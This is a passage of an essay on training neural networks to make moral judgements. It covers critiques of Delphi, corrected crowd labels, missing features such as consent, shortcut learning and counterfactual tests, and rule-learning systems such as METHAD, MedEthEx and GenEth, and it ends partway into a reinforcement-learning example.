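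Talat and colleagues had already questioned an earlier description of Delphi's training data as diverse. The word could refer to the moral views, the labellers' backgrounds or the range of topics, and combining several datasets guarantees none of these. More diverse labellers would not solve the problem either. We should expect an accurate description of people's views to include conflicting labels, but a program that gives one verdict has to choose between them.

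A label can be a good answer to a non-moral question and still be wrong as a moral judgement. For example, Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, but Talat and colleagues point out that drinking it is unhealthy or uncomfortable, not unethical.

Talat and colleagues' central argument is that it is a category error to treat the average of people's moral judgements as the truth. When people guessed the weight of an ox at a famous contest, the average guess was very close, but an ox has a weight that anyone can check. They give the example of discrimination against Roma people, which the majority supports in some parts of Europe. A model trained on that majority's judgements could learn this view, which they think is wrong however many people hold it. Similarly, a model trained when most people accepted slavery would have learned to label it acceptable.

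The examples are convincing, but the comparison with the ox proves less than it seems to. Averaging guesses of the ox's weight works because the errors tend to cancel, and it would work just as well if nobody ever weighed the ox. If people's moral errors also cancelled, the majority would be a good guide to morality. We can weigh the ox to find out which column of the voting table applies, but we have no similar way to check whether moral errors cancel.

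Talat and colleagues also describe replacing moral debate with a model's verdicts as "populism without democracy". The verdicts rest on majority opinion, but the people they affect can't vote on them or argue back. Slavery lost its defenders partly because people argued against the common view, and a model of that view would not have produced their arguments. This is a good objection to using such a model as an authority, but a weaker one to using it as a survey, since knowing what most people think can help someone who wants to change their minds.

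### The defence from Rawls

Jiang and colleagues accept that a model trained only on a crowd's judgements will pick up the crowd's prejudices. They say Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions, and they publish its training labels without endorsing them. They argue that such a model can still be one half of a better method, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls.

In 1951, Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in which philosophers would present many cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgements. He later added that ethics has to "work from both ends". We should sometimes adjust a principle to fit a judgement that we can't give up, and sometimes adjust a popular judgement to fit a principle of justice. Philosophers call the result *reflective equilibrium*. On this view, a label is correct if it survives this adjustment, whether or not most people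 chose it.

To show what the other end might look like, Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi that also uses ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The original Delphi labels "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. The new system also runs Delphi on rewordings of the act and on its parts, and it applies the rules. Some of the resulting judgements contradict each other, so a program selects the answer that fits them with the fewest important contradictions. In this case, the answer is that the act is wrong. The new system was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary held-out items.

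This is a reasonable answer to the worry about prejudiced majorities, because the rules can be used to override the crowd's judgement. But someone has to choose the rules. Jiang and colleagues claim that learning from the crowd has the advantage of leaving less room for researchers' own values, and they give up some of that advantage when they add Gert's list. The program also does only part of what Rawls had in mind. It can set aside a rule in a particular case, but it can't identify a rule as bad and rewrite it.

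The system partly addresses the worry about debate. A user can see which rules and judgements led to the verdict and object to one of them, which isn't possible with Delphi because it gives only a verdict such as "it's wrong". Whether anyone has to consider the objection depends on the people who run the system.

### Labels from better-informed people

In 1951, Rawls wanted only the considered judgements of competent people. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg have a similar idea, but they want to start with ordinary people's judgements and correct them.

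They describe a transplant surgeon who gets a call at three in the morning and has a few minutes to decide which patient will receive a kidney. He is half asleep, has no time to read the patients' files, and presumably likes some patients more than others. His choice would be a poor label. A better one would be the choice he would make if he were not ignorant, confused or biased.

Most people agree that these things distort moral judgement, and readily accuse their opponents of them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore say that correcting for them helps people to apply their own standards rather than imposing an outside one. They get the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that a 1976 study confirmed this.

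In their method, the researchers first ask people which features should and should not decide who gets a kidney. They then show these participants pairs of patients for whom the relevant features conflict, and train a model on each participant's choices. After that, they would correct the model in different ways for different problems.

*Ignorance.* They would give some participants more information than others and measure how the choices change. Suppose 60% of people favour the patient who has waited longer. Other participants also learn that the second patient joined the list late only because he had worse doctors, and just 40% of them favour the first patient. If people agree that this fact matters, the corrected label goes to the second patient. (These numbers are made up.)

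*Confusion.* They would show participants three, six or nine features of each patient. If someone gives a feature great weight only when shown nine, the amount of information may have confused them.

To reduce bias, they would hide features such as race and gender from participants and the model. Since a postcode can still reveal race or wealth, they would also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients are equally likely to receive a kidney, and correct for any difference.

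The surgeon could then use a corrected model of his own judgements as a second opinion. He could be more confident if its answer matched his, and would have a reason to think again or ask a colleague if it didn't. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the model's answer would be evidence, not that it would be the moral truth.

This is more promising than counting votes. Researchers can easily test the correction for ignorance by giving new participants the missing facts and checking whether the model predicted their choices. They could test the correction for confusion in a similar way, but the results would be harder to interpret. A feature might matter more when a participant sees nine features because the other eight give it more importance. Particularists would expect this, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that this effect may be hard to distinguish from confusion.

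The correction for bias depends on people recognising their biases. The researchers could remove race, gender, religion and wealth with the public's approval because nearly all the participants in their early surveys said that these features should not affect who gets a kidney. A similar survey in a society that accepted slavery might have counted race as a relevant feature. More facts would have changed some minds there, but others could have known all the facts about slavery and still not cared about the slaves.

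Correcting the labels also won't make everyone agree. The participants were divided over whether a patient's violent crimes or dependent children should count. Some of them may have been confused, but others would probably keep their answer even if they were better informed and well rested. For these cases the method produces two conflicting sets of corrected labels, although only one patient can receive the kidney.

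## What happens when a morally relevant feature is missing?

Correct labels don't help a network if its inputs leave out the facts the labels depend on. A surgeon and an attacker may both cut someone on purpose. The surgery is usually permissible because the patient consented, but inputs that cover only harm and voluntariness don't include consent.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 voluntary cuttings, of which 70 are assaults labelled "wrong" and 30 are operations that the patient consented to, labelled "permissible". Every label is correct. But all 100 cases have the same inputs, v = 1 and h = 1, so a classifier has to give them all the same verdict. The most accurate classifier labels them all "wrong", which misclassifies the 30 operations and gives 70% accuracy. With a million cuttings in the same proportions, it would still misclassify 300,000. Adding a hidden layer wouldn't help either,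 because it can only recombine features already in the input.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let x be the features that the classifier receives, P(x) the share of all cases that have those features, and q(x) the share of those cases whose correct label is "wrong". The best verdict for each x is the more common label, so the unavoidable errors are the cases with the less common one:

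lowest possible error = Σ P(x) × min(q(x), 1 − q(x))

Statisticians call this the *Bayes error*. All the cuttings have the same x, with q(x) = 0.7, so the lowest possible error is 0.3.

Adding a feature can't raise the minimum number of errors, since a classifier could always ignore it. It lowers that number only if it changes the best verdict for some cases. Suppose we record whether the blade was steel, and 25 of the operations and 40 of the assaults involved a steel blade. Assaults are the majority both with a steel blade (40 to 25) and without one (30 to 5), so the best classifier still labels every case an assault and gets 30 wrong. Recording consent would reduce the errors to zero.

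After training, the classifier would give each cutting a probability of about 0.7. It would give the same probability to a case on which 70% of people say "wrong" and 30% disagree, so the output doesn't show whether people disagree or a fact is missing. Asking people who know all the facts would distinguish the two, because they would agree about nearly all the cuttings but might still disagree about who should get a kidney.

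### A shortcut through the hospital

Now suppose the researcher adds a different feature, "in a hospital". It is true of 28 of the operations and 2 of the assaults.

| Place | Consented surgery | Assault | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hospital | 28 | 2 | permissible | 2 |
| Elsewhere | 2 | 68 | wrong | 2 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 96%. But the two assaults in the hospital are operations on patients who had refused, and the classifier labels both permissible. It would do the same for any other hospital operation performed without consent. It would also label it impermissible for a surgeon to operate in a tent after an earthquake, even if the patient had agreed.

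The classifier uses the hospital as a shortcut in place of consent. Held-out cases from the same source wouldn't expose this, since the classifier would get about 96% of those right too. But if an inquiry into a hospital used the classifier to check 100 operations, 40 of which went ahead without consent, the classifier would judge the other 60 correctly and miss all 40.

Adding consent as a feature fixes the problem if the records are perfect, but not immediately. If all the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent makes the hospital weight 87% as large as the consent weight. All 30 consented operations move the consent weight towards "permissible", while 28 of them move the hospital weight that way and the 2 hospital assaults move it back. Consent becomes the dominant feature only with further training, because it is the only feature that fits every case.

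Real records contain mistakes, though. Suppose there are 1,000 cuttings in the same proportions, and the record of consent is wrong in a random tenth of them. Among hospital cases with no consent on record, we should expect 28 consented operations and 18 assaults, so the best verdict is still "permissible". Among cases outside hospitals with consent on record, we should expect 18 consented operations and 68 assaults, so the best verdict is still "wrong". The most accurate classifier therefore ignores the consent record and judges only by whether the cutting happened in a hospital.

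This would be a terrible way to treat patients who said no, and more data of the same quality wouldn't change it. The researcher could decide that approving an assault is twice as bad as condemning a consented operation. The 18 assaults would then count as 36, more than the 28 consented operations, and the classifier would condemn hospital operations without recorded consent. But the two-to-one ratio is itself a moral judgement that isn't in the labels.

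Networks do learn shortcuts like this. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested a standard network that tells water birds from land birds. Its accuracy was 88.8% on average but 32.2% on the group of cases where it did worst, because it relied on whether the background was water or land. They also trained a network to recognise abnormal tissue in slides from three hospitals. It scored 95.2% on slides from those hospitals and 78.3% on slides from a fourth, where shortcuts such as the way a hospital stains its samples may no longer work.

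According to Li and colleagues, shortcuts persist because once a shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most cases, the loss on those cases is close to zero and they provide little further correction. The network may then memorise the exceptions instead of learning the feature that explains them.

Their remedy is to train a network to model what the cases with each label are like, as well as to predict labels. Such a network has to learn about the bird as well as the background. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the label that best explains a new case. This raised accuracy on the worst group of birds to 79.4%. But the method wouldn't help patients who refused surgery if consent were missing from the input. The probability that cutting someone in a hospital is permissible would still be 28/30, or 93%, because Bayes' rule would calculate it from the same counts.

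### Changing one feature at a time

A better test for shortcuts uses *counterfactual pairs*, two cases that differ in a single feature. For the classifier that knows about the hospital but not about consent, two pairs are enough:

| First case | Second case | What should happen to the verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consented operation in a hospital | The patient refused | It changes | It stays the same |
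| Consented operation in a hospital | The surgeon operates in a tent | It stays the same | It changes |

Such pairs also show whether a network uses a pattern that exists in its data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their data, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. (The same ratio for "permissible" and the hospital is 476.) A network could therefore use "never" as a shortcut, but the ratio doesn't prove that any particular network does.

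To test whether a network relied on a suspicious feature, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite examples to remove the feature without changing the correct label. A second language model checked the rewrites. If the network's probability for the label associated with the feature fell significantly, they concluded that the network had been using the feature. Of ten features that predicted the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on only six, although both were trained on the same data.

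The rewrites isolate individual features less well than the pairs in the table do. When a sentence contained several suspicious features, the language model's rewrite was meant to remove them all at once, so an effect attributed to one feature may come from another. The rewrites are still much better evidence than a correlation.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* reports that a similar shortcut can mislead researchers. The researchers had found internal features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but the moral prompts ended in "is morally". When they compared the same phrases with and without that word, most of the features detected "morally" or "ethically" and responded much less to the phrase's subject.

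A counterfactual test can only vary the features its author thinks to vary. Someone who has never considered consent won't write a pair of cases that differ only in whether the patient agrees or refuses, and could spend years testing the classifier on other features, such as the type of blade or building.

### When the concept itself is new

Guarini raises a harder version of this problem for his own network. The cases "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" share no listed feature, so a network that compares surface features can't represent them as especially alike. People recognize the similarity because both acts violate someone's autonomy, their ability to direct their own life.

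If rape, enslavement and theft each have their own input, for example, they are the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every pair is √2 (about 1.41) apart. Suppose a fourth input is 1 if the act violates autonomy in Guarini's sense, and that theft doesn't. Rape and enslavement are still 1.41 apart, but theft is now √3 (about 1.73) from both.

The new input can also change verdicts. Suppose a man takes away his adult daughter's passport to stop her leaving home, and no training case involved a passport. With only the old inputs, an additive classifier has no trained weight to apply, so the score is just the bias, say −5, and the verdict is "permissible". With the new input, the classifier might learn weights of 4 for rape, 4 for enslavement and 8 for violating autonomy, which gets the largest weight because cases of both rape and enslavement train it. The passport case then scores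 8 − 5 = 3, and the verdict is "wrong".

Guarini suggests that a separate system could infer unstated features and pass them to his network. This may be enough if the network has already learned about autonomy. If it hasn't, it can't use the extra input until somebody marks which of the old cases involve autonomy and retrains it on the new descriptions. The new features in the redescribed promise cases followed from facts already in the table, but marking the cases for autonomy requires information that nobody had recorded.

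Marking the missing feature in Guarini's 59 training cases would take less than an hour. Marking it in the 1.7 million cases in Delphi's training set would take one person about seven years of full-time work, at half a minute per case. The old labels may need checking too, because somebody who has just learned the concept of autonomy might change their mind about a husband who opens his wife's letters.

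Retraining is also a poor model of how people learn. Guarini points out that learning a concept can suddenly change how someone sees old cases, whereas retraining on every case is slow. He sketches an alternative in which a trained network might learn from a few new cases that mention autonomy, while the system that infers features learns to recognise autonomy in old ones. But he warns that whether we think an act violates someone's autonomy may depend partly on whether we already think it is wrong. If so, we can't identify all the features before reaching a verdict.

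### Measuring features in a clinic

Even when everyone agrees that a feature matters, somebody has to turn it into a number. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team did this for METHAD, a program that advises on whether to go ahead with a medical treatment. METHAD has 20 inputs and covers problems such as consent in minors, futile treatment and the withdrawal of life support, whereas MedEthEx handled one dilemma with three duties.

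Some of the inputs the user enters are fairly easy to measure, at least in principle, such as how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life and how likely this is. Quality of life is harder to measure. Meier and colleagues let the user choose the questionnaire, because different questionnaires suit different illnesses. They also warn that outsiders often underestimate how good life is for people with disabilities. This error is worse than random noise, because it would repeatedly make treatment look less worthwhile for patients with disabilities.

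The program splits consent into several inputs. The user rates the patient's capacity to decide as absent, marginal, moderate or full, although doctors usually treat capacity as a yes-or-no question. If capacity is impaired, the user also enters how well any written instructions fit the present decision and how much the person deciding on the patient's behalf knows about the patient's wishes. Patients can use a slider to show whether they would prefer a longer life or a better one.

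METHAD uses three of the four well-known principles of medical ethics: helping patients, not harming them, and respecting their autonomy. Meier and colleagues deliberately omitted the fourth, justice, because philosophers and health systems disagree about how to distribute medical resources. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, METHAD might therefore recommend treatment for both. The omission seems acceptable as long as users know about it, but a hospital manager who sees only the two recommendations may not realize that justice was left out.

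The training data came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a source gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would probably decide. The researchers also created variants by changing one value and holding the others constant, and used these counterfactual pairs for training as well as for thought experiments. METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

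METHAD's most instructive failure involved competent patients who refuse treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. The program rates each treatment from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), and it rated treating these patients against their will 0.3 to 0.6 too high. It had all the inputs it needed, but many training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and too few showed a refusal overriding that gain. The researchers reduced the error by adding variants in which autonomy decided the recommendation. So a feature can be present in the input and still have too little influence if the training cases rarely show it making a difference.

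They also consider what would happen if METHAD had no input for a loss in quality of life. It would learn to recommend any treatment that the patient agreed to and that lengthened life enough, even if the patient would spend the extra year in excruciating pain. It would attribute recommendations to the gain in life expectancy when they also depended on the absence of pain.

### Discovering features from people's judgements

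Meier and colleagues found their 20 inputs by studying what ethics committees discuss. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, tried to infer features from ordinary people's verdicts. They wrote 300 short scenarios with the help of GPT-4, 50 for each of six actions. Each of 101 participants judged 50 scenarios, saying whether they would blame the person in the scenario, support them or stay neutral. Each scenario therefore received about 17 judgements.

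In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The published shares of the vote match 10 participants supporting him, 4 staying neutral and 3 blaming him. The researchers' system, COMETH, groups scenarios about the same action if people's judgements of them split in similar ways. It measures the difference between a scenario and a group with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

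D = Σ s ln(s / c)

The sum runs over the three verdicts, where s is the share of participants who gave that verdict on the scenario and c is the same share for the group. D is zero if the shares are identical. In the group that includes the farmer scenario, 59% of judgements are supportive, 33% are neutral and 8% blame the person. The farmer scenario's D is about 0.06, below the threshold of 0.12, so it fits the group. A scenario that fits no existing group starts a new one, and groups that become similar merge.

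A language model then reads the groups for each action and lists five features that are common in each group and rare in the others. It is instructed to avoid moral words. It also marks which features each scenario has. COMETH learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a group, and predicts that group's most common verdict.

For euthanasia, one of the features the system found was explicit consent, which moved scenarios towards a group that participants supported. Nobody had to specify in advance that consent matters. A similar search might therefore find consent, the feature that the surgery classifier lacked, provided that some of the descriptions mention it.

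The researchers chose the thresholds using artificial samples of 1,000 judgements, but the real scenarios had only about 17 each. With so few judgements, a scenario has roughly a 13% chance of exceeding the threshold even if the wider population splits exactly as the group does. Some of the groups may therefore be due to chance, in which case their features explain nothing.

The method finds correlations, so it can also find shortcuts, which are features that a group shares but that aren't the reason for people's verdicts. The features for stealing include an urgent need, which plausibly matters, but also taking a bicycle for transport and taking fruit from a stall. Morlat and colleagues could test a feature by adding it to a scenario, changing nothing else, and asking new participants for their verdicts.

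The language model also makes mistakes when marking the features. It marked the farmer's scenario as containing an armed attacker, although the stranger isn't described as armed or as attacking anyone. That detail could determine whether the farmer acted in self-defence or shot a lost hiker. The prediction was still correct, even though it was based on an invented fact.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH roughly doubled agreement with the majority verdict, from about 30% to about 60%, compared with asking the same language models directly. The 30% average seems to count answers in the wrong format as failures, and some of the models often gave such answers. The largest model, Qwen, always used the right format. Its average agreement rose from 45% to 59%, and the gain was very uneven:

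| Action | Qwen alone | Qwen with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying for self-interest | 44% | 31% |

COMETH did better than Qwen on three actions and worse on the other three. It had the advantage of training on participants' verdicts on other scenarios, whereas Qwen had no examples of how these participants used "support" and "neutral". The language model apparently generated the list of features from all the scenarios, including those later held out, which may have raised COMETH's scores further.

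Morlat and colleagues also tried predicting verdicts from the features they had built into the scenarios by hand. This worked well for some actions, including euthanasia and illegal protest, but less well for others, so even the people who wrote the scenarios didn't have a complete list of what mattered to the participants.

### Does plain prose solve the problem?

Someone might object that these problems all come from using lists of features. A modern language model can process "she signed the consent form" without an input labelled "consent", and its pretraining data already included the word "autonomy". On this view, nobody has to decide in advance what matters, because a description can mention anything.

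That is a real advantage, but a description is also a selection. Take the sentence "A surgeon removed a man's appendix." It doesn't mention consent, and most readers will assume that the man agreed. A network that makes the same assumption will usually be right, and will be wrong about the patients who refused. The formula for the lowest possible error still applies if x is the whole text, because two cases with the same description must get the same verdict, however different the facts are. (A model that answers partly at random would do no better on average.)

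The person describing the case may also have an interest in the verdict. A surgeon writing the report may describe a patient who said no as "anxious before the procedure". Guarini notes that even when we see an event for ourselves, turning it into something like language may filter out details that affect how we classify it.

A missing feature is harder to notice in prose than on a form. METHAD's form always includes a question about the patient's capacity, so a missing answer is easy to see. Prose can also include details that shouldn't matter. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Zhang (2026) added irrelevant emotional images and stories to moral test cases, which shifted language models' judgements by over 30%, even in unambiguous cases.

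Models also respond to relevant details. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the consequences of an act, its emotional force and the relationships between the people involved, and nearly all of the 22 models tested changed their choices significantly. But a significant change may be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

Letting the system ask questions before it judges is a more promising use of prose. If the best verdict on a cutting depends on whether the patient consented, the system should ask. In the example of the 100 cuttings, one truthful answer per case would remove all 30 errors. The surgeon may not answer honestly, but the user would still learn from the question that information is missing.

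The system can request information only about features it has at least partly learned, and its training text also has gaps. The term "sexual harassment" came into common use only in the 1970s. Before then, someone describing why a secretary left her job might not have thought her boss's advances worth mentioning, and a network trained on such descriptions would have been unlikely to learn that the advances mattered.

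## Does predicting the right verdict amount to moral reasoning?

Even if a network has correct labels and every relevant feature, and gets all its held-out cases right, it still can't do several things we expect from someone who reasons about a case. Guarini, for example, labelled his training cases so that you may disconnect yourself from the violinist but may not end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. A friend who held both views could give us her reasons, consider our point that the two cases seem alike, respond to our objections, and perhaps be persuaded to change one of her verdicts. A plain classifier, which takes a case and returns a verdict, does badly at all four.

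Guarini says that his network can't offer reasons to itself or to anyone else. He worked out some of the reasons from its hidden layer, but the network didn't give them itself. Rissland (2006) adds that systems which store similarity as weights mostly throw away the cases, so it is hard to find out how and why they used similarity. A trained network doesn't keep a list of its training cases, so it can't cite one the way a lawyer cites a precedent.

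A classifier always gives identical inputs the same verdict, which most people do not. But people also expect an explanation when two similar cases get different verdicts, a requirement Guarini calls procedural coherence. It does not require agreement. Two people can reach opposite verdicts and both be coherent, as long as each can cite a difference between the cases that they think justifies their own verdict. A classifier can give opposite verdicts to cases that score 0.01 and −0.01, and it has no mechanism for detecting that this needs explaining.

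If someone objects to a classifier's verdict because the patient was delirious, they can enter that fact, provided the classifier has an input for delirium. But the objection "It shouldn't matter that she is poor" is about the weights, and the classifier has no input for such an objection.

*Revising a judgement.* Retraining can change a verdict, but somebody else has to decide that it needs changing, and a new label doesn't include the reason for it. Consider the made-up additive score that reproduced the verdicts of Guarini's network, in which killing counts −3 and freedom from an imposed burden counts +2. Case C, the killing that stands for abortion after rape, scored −0.5, which is impermissible. Suppose that relieving extreme suffering also counts +2, and that someone now decides C is permissible. Here are two reasons they might have:

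| Reason for the new verdict | Change to the score | C | Killing to relieve extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (old verdict) | none | −0.5 | −1 |
| Killing is no worse than letting die | killing goes from −3 to −1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Freedom from a burden matters more | freedom goes from +2 to +4 | 1.5 | −1 |

Both changes give C the same new score, but only one makes mercy killing permissible. A network that receives only the new label has no information about which change to make. Gradient descent on C would shift the weights of all its features by the same amount, whatever the person's reason was.

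### The contrast-case method

In papers from 2005 and 2006, Guarini described the *contrast-case method*, a way of testing and revising verdicts. It starts with two cases that differ in only one feature but have different verdicts. The reasoner must either defend the different verdicts or reclassify one of the cases.

| Permissible | Impermissible | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved | Jack kills Jill; Jack makes a lot of money | Defend the difference |
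| Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved | Jill kills Jack; innocent lives are saved | Reclassify one case |
| Jack lets Jill die to escape a burden | Jack kills Jill to escape a burden | People disagree |

The cases in the top row resemble two that Wallach reports from Guarini's original training set. Saving lives can justify things that making money can't, so their different verdicts are easy to defend. The cases in the middle row differ only in that the names are swapped, which can't justify different verdicts.

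These pairs resemble the counterfactual pairs researchers use to detect shortcuts. But researchers testing for a shortcut already have a view about whether the verdict should change, and here that question is still open.

A defence also commits the reasoner to judging other cases by the same principle. Anyone who defends the bottom row by saying that killing is worse than letting die should be ready to apply that to a doctor who gives a lethal injection and one who switches off a ventilator, if the cases are otherwise alike. If they won't, they have to explain why this pair is different. Reclassifying is also difficult, because the method doesn't determine which verdict to change. Thomson's argument works on people who are sure they may disconnect themselves from the violinist, but a determined opponent of abortion could decide instead that you have to stay connected to him for nine months.

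A network that only classifies cases can't work out whether the differences between them justify different verdicts, because it takes one case at a time and never compares two of its verdicts. Guarini's 326 cases form 52,975 pairs, and a separate program could quickly list those that differ in one phrase and have opposite verdicts. That program would also need a standard for which differences justify a different verdict. The standard can't come from the network's weights, since every difference that changes a verdict would then count as one that should change it. Guarini's early simulations also suggested this limit, as his networks could learn to classify cases but reclassification was harder to model.

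People have limits too. Guarini calculates that 100 cases allow a million comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Using a truth table to check that they are all consistent would take 2^1,000,000 steps. That number exaggerates the difficulty, because a truth table is about the slowest method. If the comparisons only have to fit some ranking of pairs from most to least alike, a computer could check them in seconds.

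His main point still holds, though, because nobody could do this consciously in the middle of an argument. He also doubts that it would help to hear only that one verdict makes the whole set of cases more coherent than another verdict would. It would be much more useful to hear which earlier case the disputed one resembles, and why the apparent differences between them don't matter.

### Learning a principle that people can read

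One remedy is to learn an explicit principle from the cases. MedEthEx does this for a doctor whose patient refuses treatment. For each duty, Anderson and colleagues score both options, accepting the refusal and trying again to persuade the patient, on a scale from −2 to 2. They then subtract the score of the wrong option from the score of the right one. These are the four training cases:

| Why the patient refuses | Right option | Preventing harm | Improving life | Autonomy |
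|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious objection to a life-saving antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| False rumours about a drug that only eases symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Denial of having cancer, although chemotherapy would add some months | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Depression about a facial growth that simple surgery would remove | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The program starts with a general rule and narrows it until it fits all four cases and none of their reversals. Under the resulting rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deny the patient a large benefit.

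This principle lets MedEthEx pass a contrast-case test. The patient who believes the rumours and the patient with the growth are both less than fully autonomous in their decisions, and neither risks harm by refusing treatment. They differ only in how much the treatment would improve their lives, and the principle explains why that difference matters.

Anderson and colleagues decided against giving each duty a weight because they thought weights couldn't express how the duties interact. Two of the cases show the problem. Let H, L and A be the weights for preventing harm, improving life and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3A > 4H + 4L. The cancer case requires 2H + 2L > 2A or, doubled, 4H + 4L > 4A. Together they require 3A > 4A, which is impossible for a positive weight.

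But the scale causes this problem, since it puts a fully autonomous refusal only one point above a partly autonomous one. An additive score works if full autonomy becomes a separate yes-or-no feature. Score the harm prevented and the benefit gained by treatment as 0, 1 or 2 each, and let a positive total mean "try again":

score = 2 × harm + benefit − 1.5 − 10 × (fully autonomous)

This reproduces the principle on all 18 possible cases. MedEthEx's advantage is therefore that doctors can read its principle and dispute it.

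The principle still depends on human judgement. Experts have to agree on the training cases, and in each new case someone has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest moral question.

#### GenEth

Two members of the team later removed one of these restrictions, the fixed list of duties, in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). An ethicist enters cases into the program one at a time, says which features matter in each, and picks the better option. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale for an existing feature.

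This comes close to the contrast-case method. One of their problems is whether a car should take control from its driver. Suppose the only features so far are speed and respect for the driver's choices. The ethicist says the car should stop a driver who is speeding for no reason, but not one who is rushing a passenger to hospital at the same speed. The program can't represent both verdicts consistently until the ethicist adds a feature like "prevents imminent harm". It can detect that an explanation is missing, but a person has to supply it. It also detects this only when two cases have identical features, whereas the violinist and the pregnancy are merely similar.

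Unlike a neural network, GenEth keeps its cases, and a user can trace each clause of the principle it learns back to the cases behind it. It learned a principle with five clauses from six driving cases, and satisfying any one clause is enough to make an option preferable. For example, an option is preferable under one clause if it better keeps the car in its lane, and under another if it better prevents imminent harm.

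Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. If the car took control, it would stay in the lane and hit the child. Taking control is preferable under the lane clause, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the harm clause, so the principle ranks each option above the other. None of the six training cases contained this conflict. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle, and adding this one would force the program to narrow the lane clause. A reader can find the mistake by reading the principle, but it would be much harder to find in a table of weights.

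Five ethicists answered 28 questions to test the program's principles for four kinds of problem. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions came from training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%). They disagreed most about when to accept a patient's refusal, which is the problem MedEthEx was built for. The test compared only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the ethicists would have accepted the principles behind them.

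### Checking a network's verdicts against one another

The hybrid version of Delphi keeps the network and adds a program that checks the network's judgements for contradictions. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi labels neutral.

1. The system splits the description into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". GPT-3 writes paraphrases, and a filter removes those that change the meaning.
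2. Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts. Meanwhile, a language model called COMET infers unstated facts, such as what the person probably wanted. The system searches these for words connected with killing, pain, deception and so on, and uses them to apply Gert's moral rules.
3. The system makes a graph of all these judgements and links each pair that conflicts.
4. An optimisation program decides which judgements to keep, and the majority verdict among them becomes the answer.

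In the last step, each judgement the program keeps adds 3 points to the score if it is Delphi's verdict on the original or a paraphrase, and 1 point if it is a verdict on a part or comes from a rule. Each conflicting pair adds 1 point if the program drops at least one of the two judgements.

In a simplified version of the genocide example, Delphi's output for the original is "neutral", while two paraphrases, one part and two rules point to "wrong". Suppose the neutral judgement conflicts with the other five. Keeping all six scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 points. Dropping the neutral judgement loses 3 points but adds 5 for settling the five conflicts, for a total of 14. The program therefore drops it and outputs "wrong".

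This is a sensible way to correct erratic mistakes, but it is much weaker against consistent ones. Suppose Delphi approves of a cruel act in the original wording and in both paraphrases, while two rules condemn it. If each approval conflicts with each rule, there are six conflicts. Dropping the rules earns 9 + 6 = 15 points and dropping the approvals only 2 + 6 = 8, so the program discards the rules. With these points, it would take ten rule judgements to outweigh three matching judgements from Delphi, so a prejudice that doesn't depend on wording could easily survive.

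The hybrid system beat Delphi on the difficult questions from the public, where an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of five annotators. This shows that the system agrees with people more often than Delphi does, but not that its graphs contain good reasons.

A graph shows which judgements the system kept, but it can't explain those that come straight from Delphi. If a user asks why genocide for the greater good is wrong, part of the answer is that Delphi also judges "mass genocide" negatively, but Delphi gives no reason for that judgement. There is also a risk that COMET's inferences are false, for example when it infers from a description of someone killing a bear that they wanted to protect themselves.

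### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

The problem with relabelling case C was that the new label didn't include a reason. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a system that would receive both a label and a reason. The system is for a software agent that uses *reinforcement learning*, which means it tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward.

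Their example is a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about, and some fall into the water and will drown without help. The robot pushes someone off the bridge if it moves into the square where they are standing. Suppose it has already learned two rules:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

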